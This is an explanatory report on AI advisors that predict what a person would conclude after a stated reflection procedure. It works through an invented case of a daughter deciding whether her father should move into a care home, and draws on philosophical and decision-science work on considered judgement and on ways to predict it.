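# AI systems that predict a person's considered judgement and advise them with it

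## What the advisor does and where the idea comes from

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several kinds of AI system to help people with moral and personal decisions. One kind, called the advisor in this report, estimates what a person would conclude about a question after careful reflection and tells her the estimate. Because the estimate is about her own judgement, she can in principle check it by doing the reflecting herself.

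In an invented example, a woman uses the advisor while deciding whether to move her ageing father into a care home. He has fallen twice since the spring and wants to stay in his own house. She does his shopping, drives over when he doesn't answer the phone, and is tired. On a scale from 0 (firmly against the move) to 100 (firmly for it), she enters 70 as her first answer, before reflecting. The advisor then displays a prediction that after three days, a briefing on the alternatives and a conversation with a critic, she would probably score the move at about 45, with an 80% chance of a score between 30 and 60.

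The three days, the briefing and the critic make up the reflection procedure, meaning the concrete steps that count as reflecting. The 45 and the range around it are the predicted judgement. If the forecast is right, the move is a change case, meaning a question on which her view after reflection differs from her first answer. She would cross the midpoint, from leaning for the move to leaning against it. The message contains no reasons for or against the move and no instructions, though a tired person reading it at eleven at night might well take it as an instruction.

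### What counts as a considered judgement

The forecast is about her considered judgement, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he was looking for moral principles that he could test against the judgements people make when they judge well, so he had to identify those judgements without already assuming the principles. He defined them mostly by the circumstances in which people make them. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain from it personally. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one and not especially hard. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side, and feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the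 same way. The judgement must also be intuitive, by which Rawls means that the judge may have thought about it at length but did not derive it by systematically applying an ethical principle.

The daughter fails this test because she could regain her evenings or lose an inheritance to care-home fees, and she will live with the result either way. Rawls deliberately excluded such judges because fear and partiality get in the way of justice. Under a strict reading of his definition, hardly anyone can form a considered judgement on the decisions they would most want personal advice about.

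Other conditions served his project, but an advisor doesn't need them. He barred the systematic use of principles because a judgement derived from a principle cannot test it. The daughter isn't testing principles, so she can reason from utilitarianism without circularity. He also required agreement among many judges, which makes little sense for advice to one person. The nearest equivalent is that she would hold the same view if someone asked her again next month. His requirement of certainty would exclude the honest result that she is still torn after three days.

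By 1971 Rawls defined considered judgements more loosely, as those a person makes when the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply: she isn't upset, frightened or hesitant, she has no stake in the matter, and she has the ability and the opportunity to get it right. Without the condition about having no stake, this is close to what an advisor needs. For this purpose, a considered judgement is the view a person holds after reflecting under stated good conditions, such as having enough time, the relevant facts and the main arguments on each side.

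The conditions must be stated because philosophers disagree about which ones make reflection good, and a forecast can't be right or wrong until someone writes them down. A considered judgement in this sense can still change. Rawls expected people to revise theirs once they saw the principles behind them.

### Will choose, would judge, is right

The advisor's message is that the daughter would judge against the move after reflection. It doesn't follow that she will choose to keep him at home, or that keeping him at home is right, though she could take the message to mean either.

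She may finish the three days at 45 and sign the papers anyway, because a room has come free and her brother has already paid the deposit. She may also be mistaken in finishing at 45, perhaps because the briefing understated the risk of another fall, or because most of her reluctance comes from a dread of looking heartless that no critic mentioned. Each claim also needs different evidence. We can learn what she will choose by waiting to see what she signs, but to learn what she would judge, someone has to take her through the procedure and ask her again. Deciding what is right requires argument about her father, his safety and his wishes, and no observation of her can settle it.

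O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, draw nearly the same distinctions among the ways a person might want to improve her moral decisions. Their example is Flora, who is choosing lunch after her friends have argued about meat. She may conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef anyway. She may misjudge by her own standards, for instance because she wrongly believes that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or her basic values may be mistaken, as she begins to suspect when a friend describes factory farms. A forecast of considered judgement is meant to help with the second problem. It doesn't help with weakness of will, and it addresses Flora's basic values only if the reflection procedure does.

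What a person would judge still has some connection to what is right, or nobody would care about the forecast. Some philosophers think an ideally placed judge's disapproval makes an act wrong, while others think it is only evidence that the act is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that their proposal needs only the claim about evidence. The advisor's position is one step weaker, because the number on the daughter's screen is evidence of what she would think, which is itself evidence, of uncertain strength, about what she should do.

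### Systems that do something else

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that applies values the user declares. If a user enters that she cares about animal welfare, the software finds her a restaurant that fits. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do x". The daughter might enter that her father's safety comes first and his wish to stay at home second. The software would then gather facts on falls, staffing and cost, and rank the options by how well they fit those priorities. It could not determine whether she would still put safety first after three days.

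The software can prompt reflection, though. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian whom the software advises to give most of his income to charity. He finds this too much, and either settles on giving a third or decides that he is not a utilitarian after all. The advice leads him to reconsider, but the software does not estimate what he will conclude.

Later proposals move closer to prediction, though even the original version could interview a user who had no moral theory and work out rules from her answers. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the moral advisor from a language model that learns from a person's past and present writing and infers values that shift over time. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) separates the values a person states, the values she aspires to and the way she behaves. It argues for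 "co-reasoning", in which the user keeps deliberating and has to face the mismatches between them. All of this would help forecast the daughter's judgement, but even a well-inferred list of her values is not an estimate of what she would conclude after weighing them for three days.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes, by contrast, an assistant that gives no verdict. As O'Neill and colleagues describe the proposal, the user would "deliberate in dialogue" with an assistant that tests her beliefs on factual, logical and ethical grounds. It might ask the daughter when she last talked to her father about the nights, or why a fall at home seems worse to her than a fall in an institution. Such an assistant is compatible with the advisor and could serve as the critic in the reflection procedure.

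The Socratic design is a reaction to what Lara and Deckers call exhaustive enhancement, in which designers build a conception of morality into a machine and everyone else obeys it. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory to build in, that the machine will sometimes err, that it is not a moral agent, that moral progress would stop, and that morality itself would die. An advisor that predicts the user's own judgement avoids the disagreement over theories, because nobody has to choose one for her, but it can still err. The worry about progress also still applies on a smaller scale, since a model that has learned from the daughter's past answers may hold her to the views she had then.

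Lara and Deckers give the example of Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some animals on a beach that look like mussels but are not. He ought to stay open to whatever he notices about them, and Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could, because its designers fix its parameters beforehand. They were writing before today's language models, which can at least discuss an unfamiliar animal without assuming it is a mussel. But the difficulty remains for prediction. If the father tells his daughter on the second evening that he is frightened when it gets dark, her considered judgement may depend on that remark, which no model of her could have contained.

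Other systems argue for a view of their own. A general chatbot may tell the daughter that an old man's wish to stay in his house outweighs the risk of another fall, and give reasons. Giubilini and Savulescu would let their software become something like this, an adviser and "perhaps even persuader".

These designs are easiest to tell apart by what would show each one to be wrong. Software that applies declared values is wrong if it gets the facts wrong or draws the wrong conclusion from those values. A system that argues is wrong if its reasons are bad. A Socratic assistant makes no claim about the answer, so it can be unhelpful but hardly mistaken about the move. Even if the advisor produces excellent reasons, it is wrong if the daughter goes through the procedure and comes out at 80.

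### From the ideal observer to a forecast

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement is a statement about how an ideal observer would react. Giubilini and Savulescu summarise this observer as someone who knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth was explaining what moral words mean, and his theory does not require that anyone could consult the observer. One critic, Harrison, replied that no such observer exists.

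Firth made the observer omniscient because limiting it to the morally relevant facts would have required an account of moral relevance first, and that would have assumed part of what he was trying to define. Giubilini and Savulescu want working software, which cannot be omniscient, so they use each user's values to determine which facts matter. The drawback is that each user then has a separate observer instead of Firth's single one, but this seems acceptable for personal advice.

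Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also start from Firth. Their observer is informed, rational and impartial, and they propose to approximate its reactions with machine learning, using people's answers in surveys and experiments. Idealisation means asking what a person would judge if she were better informed, calmer or less biased, and their proposal makes the answer something to predict. As a precedent, they cite Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). Marshall held that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed. He was predicting the considered judgement of a whole country without any data on individuals. His prediction can be tested by informing people and then asking them, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming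 it.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, began predicting human judgement for a different reason. They could not write down everything people care about, so they had machines learn it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. In reward modelling, a program learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate a new output, and a second program learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. O'Neill and colleagues list both among the ways an ethics assistant might learn a user's values from her feedback. In alignment work, the prediction normally guides the machine and the person never sees it, whereas the advisor shows the same kind of prediction to the person it is about. Quick ratings are more or less first answers, which is why some researchers have tried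 to predict slow judgements from fast ones.

### The surgeon at 3 a.m.

The clearest example of why someone would want such a forecast comes from a kidney transplant surgeon who spoke to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. At 3 a.m. someone woke him to say that a car crash had killed a kidney donor and that he had to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He had only a few minutes, because the chances of a successful transplant were falling and the staff had to prepare the patient. He was groggy, could not go through the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

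Hospitals have ethics committees partly so that decisions like this don't rest on one tired person. But committees often meet too briefly to hear everyone, their members rarely have time to read everything, and they risk groupthink. A system that had already learned how the surgeon judges such cases when rested could show him, in the few minutes he has, whom he would probably have chosen.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer the complaint that this imposes somebody else's standards on him. The sources of error they want to remove are ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias, and most people already accept that moral judgements should not rest on these. People readily cite them against their opponents. For example, the daughter's brother can say that she is too exhausted to think straight, and she can say that he has never spent a night at the house. A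 prediction of what each would judge without the defect might help them settle the disagreement better than trading accusations would, if both trust the prediction.

A system may only partly deliver this correction. In one version that the paper discusses, the computer learns from the answers of people in an experiment, who are less tired and less hurried than the surgeon. A rested person's answer is better than a tired one's, but it may still fall well short of a considered judgement. The experiment doesn't by itself supply the missing charts or the arguments for the patient he likes less, and any biases that participants bring to it will show up in the predictions.

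The argument is also weaker for the daughter than for the surgeon, because she can take three days to reflect. He has to decide before the kidney spoils, so for him a forecast replaces reflection that will never happen. If she is going to take the three days anyway, it isn't obvious that she gains anything from hearing the likely result on the first evening, and she may lose something. The advisor could be useful earlier, by telling her that this question, out of the dozens she has to settle about her father this month, is one on which her first answer probably won't last.

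### The order of the work

Whoever builds the daughter's advisor must first decide which reflected judgement to predict, because she may reach one score after three days with a critic and another after three weeks in her father's spare room. The builder then has to learn enough about her to estimate that judgement, and test whether such estimates are right by having real people go through the procedure. Even if the estimate is accurate, whether to tell her remains an open question, because reading "45" may itself move her towards 45, so the builder has to measure how being told affects her judgement. The builder can then choose what to show her, when and in what words, and plan both for when she agrees with the prediction and for when she doesn't. After that, someone has to monitor, over months and many decisions, whether she relies on the advisor more than its record warrants.

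## Deciding which judgement to predict

In the invented care-home case, if the daughter spent three weeks in her father's spare room, her score might move to 80 because she had learned what his nights are like, or to 15 because she had found that she could cope with them. Either score would be as much her view "after reflection" as the 45 that the advisor predicts she would give after three days with a critic.

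A builder could start from a person's present view and remove the errors the person would admit to. The builder could also predict the view the person would still hold after hearing every counter-argument or, more abstractly, a view that further reflection would not change. These approaches can give different answers for the same person, and none of them settles practical matters such as how long the person has to reflect.

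### Removing the errors she would admit

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to remove errors that people themselves would admit, such as ignorance, confusion and bias. They compare the corrected judgement to a speaker's competence in a language, which linguists distinguish from the slips she makes when she talks. On this view, the daughter's 70 may reflect such errors, and the builder should predict the score she would give without them.

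Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also suggest ways to detect the effects of ignorance and confusion. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers can give people no information, a little, a moderate amount or a lot, and see how their judgements change. If someone's judgement changes when she learns a fact, her earlier judgement depended on not knowing it. If she also agrees that the fact is relevant, she has reason by her own standards to prefer the later judgement. To measure confusion, researchers can describe each option by three features, then six, then nine. If a feature matters to someone only when many are listed, she may be confused. They haven't tested all of these methods, and they admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable sensitivity to context.

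Correcting an error doesn't lead everyone to the same decision. Cancer patients who join early trials of a drug often expect far more benefit than the odds support. If they understood the odds, some might withdraw and others might still take part. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat how patients would divide as an empirical question.

Part of this works well for the daughter. Suppose she doesn't know that the council would pay for a night carer. When she learns this from the briefing, her score drops from 70 to 58, and she agrees that the fact matters. She would also admit that someone who has slept four hours isn't at their best.

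Bias is harder to correct for. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards oneself, one's family and one's friends as bias, which is right for a surgeon deciding which of two patients gets a kidney. But if the daughter gave her father no more weight than a stranger on the home's waiting list, she would lose most of her reason for agonising about the move. She might at first call her wish to have her evenings back selfish, then later think that her own life matters too. Sometimes she needs to reflect on whether a feeling is an error, so the system's builder can't always remove it beforehand.

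The approach also has no natural stopping point. She will always be ignorant of something, and the list of errors doesn't determine how much more she should read.

### The view that survives argument

In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) define the judgement to predict in terms of arguments instead of errors. They write for decision analysts, who help clients make decisions and want to give advice that their clients will endorse. A person's deliberated judgement is roughly the set of propositions she would find well-grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account.

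The definition starts with a topic T, the set of propositions on which she wants to take a stance, and a set S\* of arguments. S\* can mean all the arguments available around the time of the decision, or all the arguments anyone could ever raise, including those nobody has thought of yet. An argument s supports a proposition t if she thinks that, should s hold, she ought to accept t. An argument s′ trumps s if she thinks that s′ makes s ineffective. She may think so one day and not the next, so Cailloux and Meinard add the idea of a perspective, which covers the arguments she has in mind at the time and also things like her mood. They then define four terms:

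- An argument s is *decisive* if no argument in S\* trumps it in any perspective.
- A proposition t is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition t is *untenable* if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective.
- Her *deliberated judgement* is the set {t ∈ T : t is justifiable}.

One argument is that the daughter's father should move into a care home because he has fallen twice. She may think a second argument, that people fall in care homes too, trumps it. A third argument may trump the second: somebody in the home would find him within minutes, whereas he could lie on the floor of his own house until morning. She can then combine the first and third into one longer argument that answers the objection. If nothing trumps the longer argument in any perspective, it is decisive, and "he should move"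 belongs to her deliberated judgement, even if she would have denied it before hearing the argument.

"He should stay" may also be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard allow two incompatible propositions to be justifiable at once, because a person may find both equally well supported even after considering all the arguments. A proposition can also be neither justifiable nor untenable. These categories are more informative than the advisor's scale, on which a score of 50 could mean that both cases hold up or that neither persuades her much.

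An analyst can't observe any of this directly, since that would require putting the daughter into every perspective she could ever occupy. So the analyst builds a model of her, which records which arguments support which propositions and which arguments trump which, and tests it with simple questions. The model passes if it meets three requirements:

1. When the model uses an argument to support a proposition, she agrees that it does support it.
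2. When she thinks that a counter-argument trumps that argument, the model has a reply that she agrees trumps the counter-argument.
3. When the model leaves a proposition unsupported, it has, for every argument in favour of that proposition, a counter-argument that she agrees trumps it.

Passing the test would show little if her answers today didn't reveal what she would think in other perspectives. Cailloux and Meinard therefore prove a theorem that assumes four conditions. Under *answerability*, she changes her mind about whether s′ trumps s only when some further argument trumps s′. *Closure under reinstatement* applies when an objection trumps an argument but a decisive argument always trumps the objection. It requires that she then has a version of the original argument that neither this objection nor any new one trumps. *Bounded width* rules out an argument with infinitely many counter-arguments.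 *Bounded length* rules out endless chains of counter-arguments, including circles. If all four conditions hold, every proposition in T is either justifiable or untenable, some model passes the test, and any model that passes gives her deliberated judgement exactly.

Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic". Even slightly rewording an objection creates a new argument, and badly phrased arguments can easily lead a person back to where she started. Their second theorem therefore requires weaker conditions on a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. A set covers the topic if she could dismiss any argument outside the set or replace it with ones inside. An analyst can treat the conditions as assumptions about how people reason, as hypotheses to check with data, or as rules that the person agrees to follow.

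Answerability would probably give the daughter the most trouble. On Sunday she thinks that "he would rather risk the floor than leave his house" trumps the argument from safety. On Monday, after a bad night, she thinks it doesn't. The condition still holds if she can give a reason for the change, perhaps that he doesn't remember lying there for four hours and so isn't weighing the risk at all, but if she is merely exhausted, it fails and the theorem no longer applies. She could promise in advance not to let her mood change her mind, but people cannot always keep such a promise, and Cailloux and Meinard accept that the process then breaks down.

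They propose this test but report no trial of it on a real decision, so their paper doesn't show how often people meet even the weaker conditions. Still, the framework, unlike error-correction, gives the builder a reason to include a critic. Someone who has never had to defend a score may have based it on an argument she would abandon once she heard the reply.

### A view that further reflection leaves unchanged

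Thinking about one question usually means answering others first. To decide about the move, the daughter needs a view on whether her father would settle, whether she could manage another winter, and whether her reluctance is love or guilt. Each of these deserves its own few days of thought. A definition from AI alignment research tries to give her all of those days at once, in four steps:

1. Take any function J that returns an answer to every question. It may be a poor one.
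2. Give her a question Q, a few days, and free use of J along with her ordinary means of thinking and finding out. Write R[Q, J] for the answer she reaches.
3. Imagine doing this for every question, each time starting again from the same few days. Her answers together form a new function, R[J]. Since she could consult J as often as she liked, R[J] should be at least as good as J.
4. If R[J] = J, reflecting with J's help just returns the answers that J already gave. Her considered judgement is a J of this kind, which mathematicians would call a fixed point of R.

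This works well in chess. Whether White wins from one position depends on the positions that can follow, and so on until checkmate, which anyone can recognise. But the daughter's questions can be circular. Whether he should move depends partly on whether her reluctance is only guilt, and she may judge that by asking whether she would still be reluctant if the move were clearly right.

Even with circles, a fixed point always exists if J may answer at random. Questions and answers are computer files of limited size, so there are finitely many of them. A random J gives each possible answer to each question some probability, and all such functions form a closed, bounded space that also contains every mixture of two of its members. She can consult J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of what she writes.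 R is therefore a continuous map from this space into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it maps at least one J to itself.

A simplified version with one question shows what the theorem leaves open. Let p be the probability that J answers "move", and suppose the daughter uses J in one of four ways.

| How she uses J | Probability that she writes "move" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.3, whatever J answers | p = 0.3 |
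| Contradicts it | 1 − p | p = 0.5 |
| Copies it | p | every p from 0 to 1 |
| Asks three times and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ | p = 0, 0.5 and 1 |

If she always contradicts J, no definite answer can be a fixed point, which is why the proof needs randomness. Every answer is a fixed point if she copies J, so the definition gives no information about what she thinks. The majority rule gives three fixed points, and two of them are certain answers that contradict each other.

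A unique fixed point can still be a bad one. Suppose J replies to every question with "a good daughter wouldn't need to ask", and the reply shames her into writing the same thing each time. Then R[J] = J, but she has learned nothing about her father. Reflection also doesn't help much if the person can't reason well about the question. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first answer. Adults may reflect better because they can ask how to approach a question, what they have overlooked and where their reasoning might be going wrong, and then use the answers. This seems plausible for many questions, but it is a hope about how people reason that Brouwer's theorem does not support.

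The daughter wouldn't know whether her father would settle either, however long she reflected. It may be sensible to book him in for a fortnight to find out.

A builder can use the check without giving her the oracle. After she finishes the procedure, the builder can let her continue for another day and ask again. If her score changes sharply, the first stopping point was arbitrary. If it stays the same, the extra day made no difference, though another kind of critic might have.

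### Several places to stop

One objection is that people's conclusions depend on how they reach them. They judge the same case differently on different days, or when the order or wording changes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to learn how these effects work and then predict what a person would judge if she had seen both versions. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but she would still have to see one version first. For example, a daughter who reads about falls before loneliness may interpret the loneliness in light of the falls.

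The builder can choose the order by tossing a coin and predict the whole spread of results. The forecast then has to show that spread. If she would finish near 25 when she hears her father's side first and near 65 when she hears it last, an average of 45 describes a score she would hardly ever give. It would be better, and perhaps more useful, to tell her, "You could go either way, depending on where you start."

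### Why listen to an idealised self?

Philosophers including Connie Rosati, David Sobel and David Enoch have asked why an idealised version of a person should have any authority over the actual one. An idealised version of the daughter would have read every study of falls, lived through both outcomes and never be tired or frightened. If she scores the move at 90, the actual daughter could reasonably reply that this woman is a stranger, because learning all of that would have changed what she cares about. She might remember the attachment to the old house the way people remember a childhood fear. It isn't even clear that such a person could exist, since anyone who has lived through one outcome comes to the other already changed.

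There is also a dilemma about why a builder should idealise the daughter's judgement. If the aim is to follow what she cares about, the builder could ask her as she is, but consulting an imaginary version of her seems an odd way to reach the right decision about her father.

I think the advisor can answer most of this, because it treats the daughter's considered judgement as evidence. She has the same reason to trust that judgement as a short-sighted person has to trust what they see with glasses on. Her score of 70 partly reflects a false belief that no night carer is available, and she doesn't want to base her decision on a false belief. But this answer assumes that there is something for her to see more clearly, either a fact about her father or a lasting concern of her own. Where there isn't, as when she is choosing between two equally good homes, an idealised score is little more useful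 to her than her actual one.

It also matters how much the idealised person differs from the real one. The woman who finishes the procedure on Monday evening will have the same father and brother as the daughter has now, and nearly the same memories. Her judgement has authority because she is similar enough for the daughter to recognise herself in her, and that authority weakens as the builder adds years of study or removes more of her feelings. Idealising less corrects fewer errors, but it makes the result easier to test and gives the daughter more reason to listen to it.

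### People without stable standards

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) review research in moral psychology and argue that people have no single stable moral framework for an advisor to find, contrary to what both idealisation and fixed advisors assume. People construct their values as a situation requires, and framing, experience, incentives and goals all affect the result. In their account, one system in the brain attaches learned value directly to actions while another estimates each action's outcomes, and the balance between them shifts. So there is never a time when a person is free of bias and can enter her true values into a machine.

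They mainly criticise Giubilini and Savulescu's software, which applies values that the user declares. Their criticism applies less fully to the advisor, because it predicts what its user will answer at the end of a stated procedure and doesn't need to find a value she already held. A judgement she constructs on the third day can be as predictable as one she has held since childhood. The tests described later will show how much her answers vary, and a builder can widen the predicted range to match.

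But Liu and colleagues' argument weakens the first option in this section. They think it is useful that people weigh the features of a case differently in different situations, since social life keeps producing situations that no fixed ranking fits. In their example, people attend more to causes, control and the size of the harm when they blame, and more to motives when they praise, though they assume that praise and blame mirror each other. Someone might ask an advisor to correct this asymmetry as an error, but praise and blame serve different purposes. The daughter may likewise be harder on herself for choosing the home than she would be on her brother for the same choice. A builder should let her say whether she considers this a mistake before the system corrects it.

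Liu and colleagues also say that a system able to handle every person's changing priorities in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence. A system has to do much less if it covers only one question, one person and one weekend, but its builder should still avoid promising to reveal what that person "really" values.

### The self in the record and the self she hopes to be

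Suppose the daughter has been writing to her father and friends for ten years that she would never put him in a home. A model of her based on those messages might predict a score of 20. But over the past year she has been trying to stop treating every refusal as a betrayal, and very little of that effort appears in the messages.

Giubilini and colleagues think that values are fairly stable over months but change over longer periods, partly through the choices people make. In their example, Alex cares about family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. Their proposed advisor detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between family visits are growing, and that over a year career has come to outweigh family. Alex can then decide whether she intended this. Her calendar and email alone aren't enough to tell whether her values changed or she merely stopped living up to them.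 Giubilini and colleagues also report a reviewer's worry that such a system could bias a person's development and make its own description of that person come true.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold a person to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever she professes now. In the paper's design, the system keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. If she rejects what the models imply, they may be inaccurate, she may have changed, or the models may be accurate and she may be mistaken or insincere about herself.

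Her own words help identify the first two. "I never thought that" suggests a bad model, and "I no longer think that" suggests a change. The third is difficult because an excuse can sound like a change of heart. The paper treats a feeling of having betrayed oneself as some evidence of a lapse, and a feeling of distance from the old value as some evidence of real change. It gives Huckleberry Finn as a counterexample, because he feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. The daughter's guilt about moving her father could mislead an advisor in the same way. The paper's rule is to support the outlook that the user has endorsed after deliberation, to ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, and to leave the models unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

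The advisor described in this report predicts the score that the daughter, as she is now, would give after the procedure. Ten years of messages are evidence about that score, but they don't override it. Predicting her score is easier than coaching her towards a better self. Predicting the verdict of the woman she hopes to be would be a different project, and much harder to check, because she can't yet give a score as that woman. The builder can still ask her at the start whether she is trying to change how she thinks about her father, and give her answer more weight than an old message.

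Some changes also take time that no briefing can replace. Stefan Torges published an essay, *How long is the long reflection?*, with the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." The daughter could learn in an afternoon what night care involves, but she would need a whole winter to become someone who has done it that long, or someone who has visited a home every Sunday and seen whether her father was cheerful there.

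Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, raises the same problem for economists who want AI to help people make choices that they endorse on reflection. A choice may satisfy someone now and look wrong to her years later, and economists have to decide which assessment counts. Nagaraj also reports a small simulation in which an AI agent, built to be drawn to a luxury car against its own considered preference, corrected itself after a prompt to reflect but not after a general nudge towards practicality. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because the experimenters wrote the agent's considered preference themselves and so knew the right answer, which nobody knows in the daughter's case.

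### A written specification

The builder therefore has to choose a procedure, write it down before making any forecast, and accept that a different choice could have been reasonable. The following specification for the care-home case is invented.

| Item | What the builder writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether her father moves, within two months, into the home that has offered him a room |
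| Duration | From 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Monday. She answers then, whether or not she feels finished |
| Materials | A ten-page briefing on his falls, the risks in each setting, costs, night care, live-in care and the home's last inspection, with the three best arguments for each side. One person who favours the move and one who opposes it approve the text beforehand |
| Order | A coin toss decides which side's arguments she reads first |
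| Conversations | An hour with her father on Saturday, and an hour on Sunday with a critic who argues against whichever side she then favours. She may talk to anyone else and keeps a list |
| The forecast | She does not see it before she answers |
| Final question | "Taking everything into account, how far do you support this move?", from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for) |
| Exceptions | If he falls again or the home withdraws the room, the run no longer tests the forecast |

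Three days give her three nights of sleep, if someone else takes her father's calls, and the home will probably hold the room that long. The briefing deals with errors she would admit to, and the critic is included for the reason Cailloux and Meinard give. The conversation with her father makes her judgement harder to predict, since he may tell her something new. Leaving it out would make the forecast more accurate, but she would have less reason to respect the judgement it predicts.

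The rule about hiding the forecast defines the target. In ordinary use, she may read "45" on the first evening and never go through the procedure. The forecast must still predict the answer she would have given after the procedure if she hadn't seen it. Otherwise, the advisor would be predicting its own influence on her.

The final question asks how far she supports the move, not whether she will sign the papers. The builder can ask her again after another day and after six months. The six-month score is relevant to Nagaraj's question about later reappraisal, but it should be recorded separately, because the forecast was only about Monday and by then she will have lived with one of the two decisions.

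## Learning about the person and making the prediction

The specification's target is the daughter's score at 6 p.m. on Monday, and the advisor has to predict it on Friday. By then the builder may have her first answer of 70, some of her earlier decisions, her messages, and results from other people who have been through a similar weekend. Which method will work depends mostly on which of these the builder has.

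### Fitting a formula to past decisions

The oldest method needs a record of someone's decisions and the information behind each one. Suppose a clinical psychologist has diagnosed several hundred patients from their scores on the same set of tests. A researcher uses regression to find the weights on the scores that best reproduce the diagnoses. The resulting formula is a model of the psychologist, because it was fitted to the psychologist's diagnoses rather than the patients' true conditions.

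In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when such a model would be more accurate than the person it was based on. On the diagnostic task he studied, the models were generally more accurate than the clinicians, even when he built them from a small set of cases and compared them with the clinicians on new ones.

A formula fitted to a clinician's diagnoses can outperform the clinician, and the usual explanation is that clinicians are inconsistent. A tired clinician may read the same scores differently from one day to the next, but a formula always gives the same result, and fitting it to hundreds of diagnoses averages out the lapses. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the same technique for forecasting and reports three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

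The psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that any formula that adds up the relevant scores may beat human judges, provided each weight has the right sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* supports this with evidence that formulas outperform clinical intuition even with equal weights. If Dawes is right, a model of a psychologist's judgements could succeed without capturing anything particular to that psychologist.

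This matters for an advisor, which has to capture something particular to the daughter. The early studies could also check their predictions against an outside answer, such as a student's later grades, whereas she is the only source of her Monday score. A model of her first answers could still remove random variation, for example if she would say 70 tonight and 62 tomorrow morning, but not an error that she makes every time. If she has never heard that the council pays for night carers, a model of her past opinions will leave out that option too.

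### Inventing the decisions: the kidney model

The daughter has never moved a parent before, so she has no record of similar decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid this problem in their kidney project by inventing decisions for people to make. They first ask the public which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney, and they also plan to ask doctors and hospital administrators. They then clarify the answers, merge duplicates, add features that moral philosophers have proposed, and show the edited list to new participants, who can object to any item. Almost all participants so far agree that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agree that race, religion and wealth should not. Participants disagree more about criminal records and dependants.

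People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. So the researchers present pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one who has two children and one who has no children but has waited longer. The participant chooses one patient or flips a coin, and her coin flips show which differences she considers too small to matter. The researchers then use machine learning to estimate the weights that best reproduce her choices, and test those weights on choices they held back.

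Logistic regression is one standard way to estimate such weights. In an invented example, a participant's weights are 0.5 for each child and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Patient A has two more children than patient B, which adds 1.0 to A's side, but B has waited six years longer, which subtracts 0.6 and leaves 0.4 in A's favour. The model converts this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, that the participant would choose A. Anyone can read the weights and compare them with what she says matters to her.

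The number of possible conflicts rises fast with the number of features. Each feature can favour A or B, so three features give 8 patterns and eight features give 256, before the researchers vary the size of each difference. They therefore have to pick the pairs that reveal most about the weights.

They also need to know how much a person's choices vary for no reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes an experiment with eight features and five sessions, up to three days apart, in which six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Two different answers to the same pair in one session are probably noise, but someone who switches in the third session and keeps to the new answer may have changed her mind. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes similar experiments, with 30 and then 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Repeated sessions require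 patience, though, and in the five-session experiment only 132 of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions completed all five.

Adding up weights can also misrepresent how a person thinks. Five children may count in a patient's favour until the participant learns that the patient was convicted of child abuse. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some participants treated a patient's lifestyle as a sign of how well the patient would look after the new kidney, while others treated it as past misconduct. Both groups could give drinking the same weight yet disagree about a patient who stopped years ago. Fairness was an absolute constraint for some participants and a flexible consideration for others. A weighted sum can't represent an absolute constraint, because enough points on other features will outweigh it.

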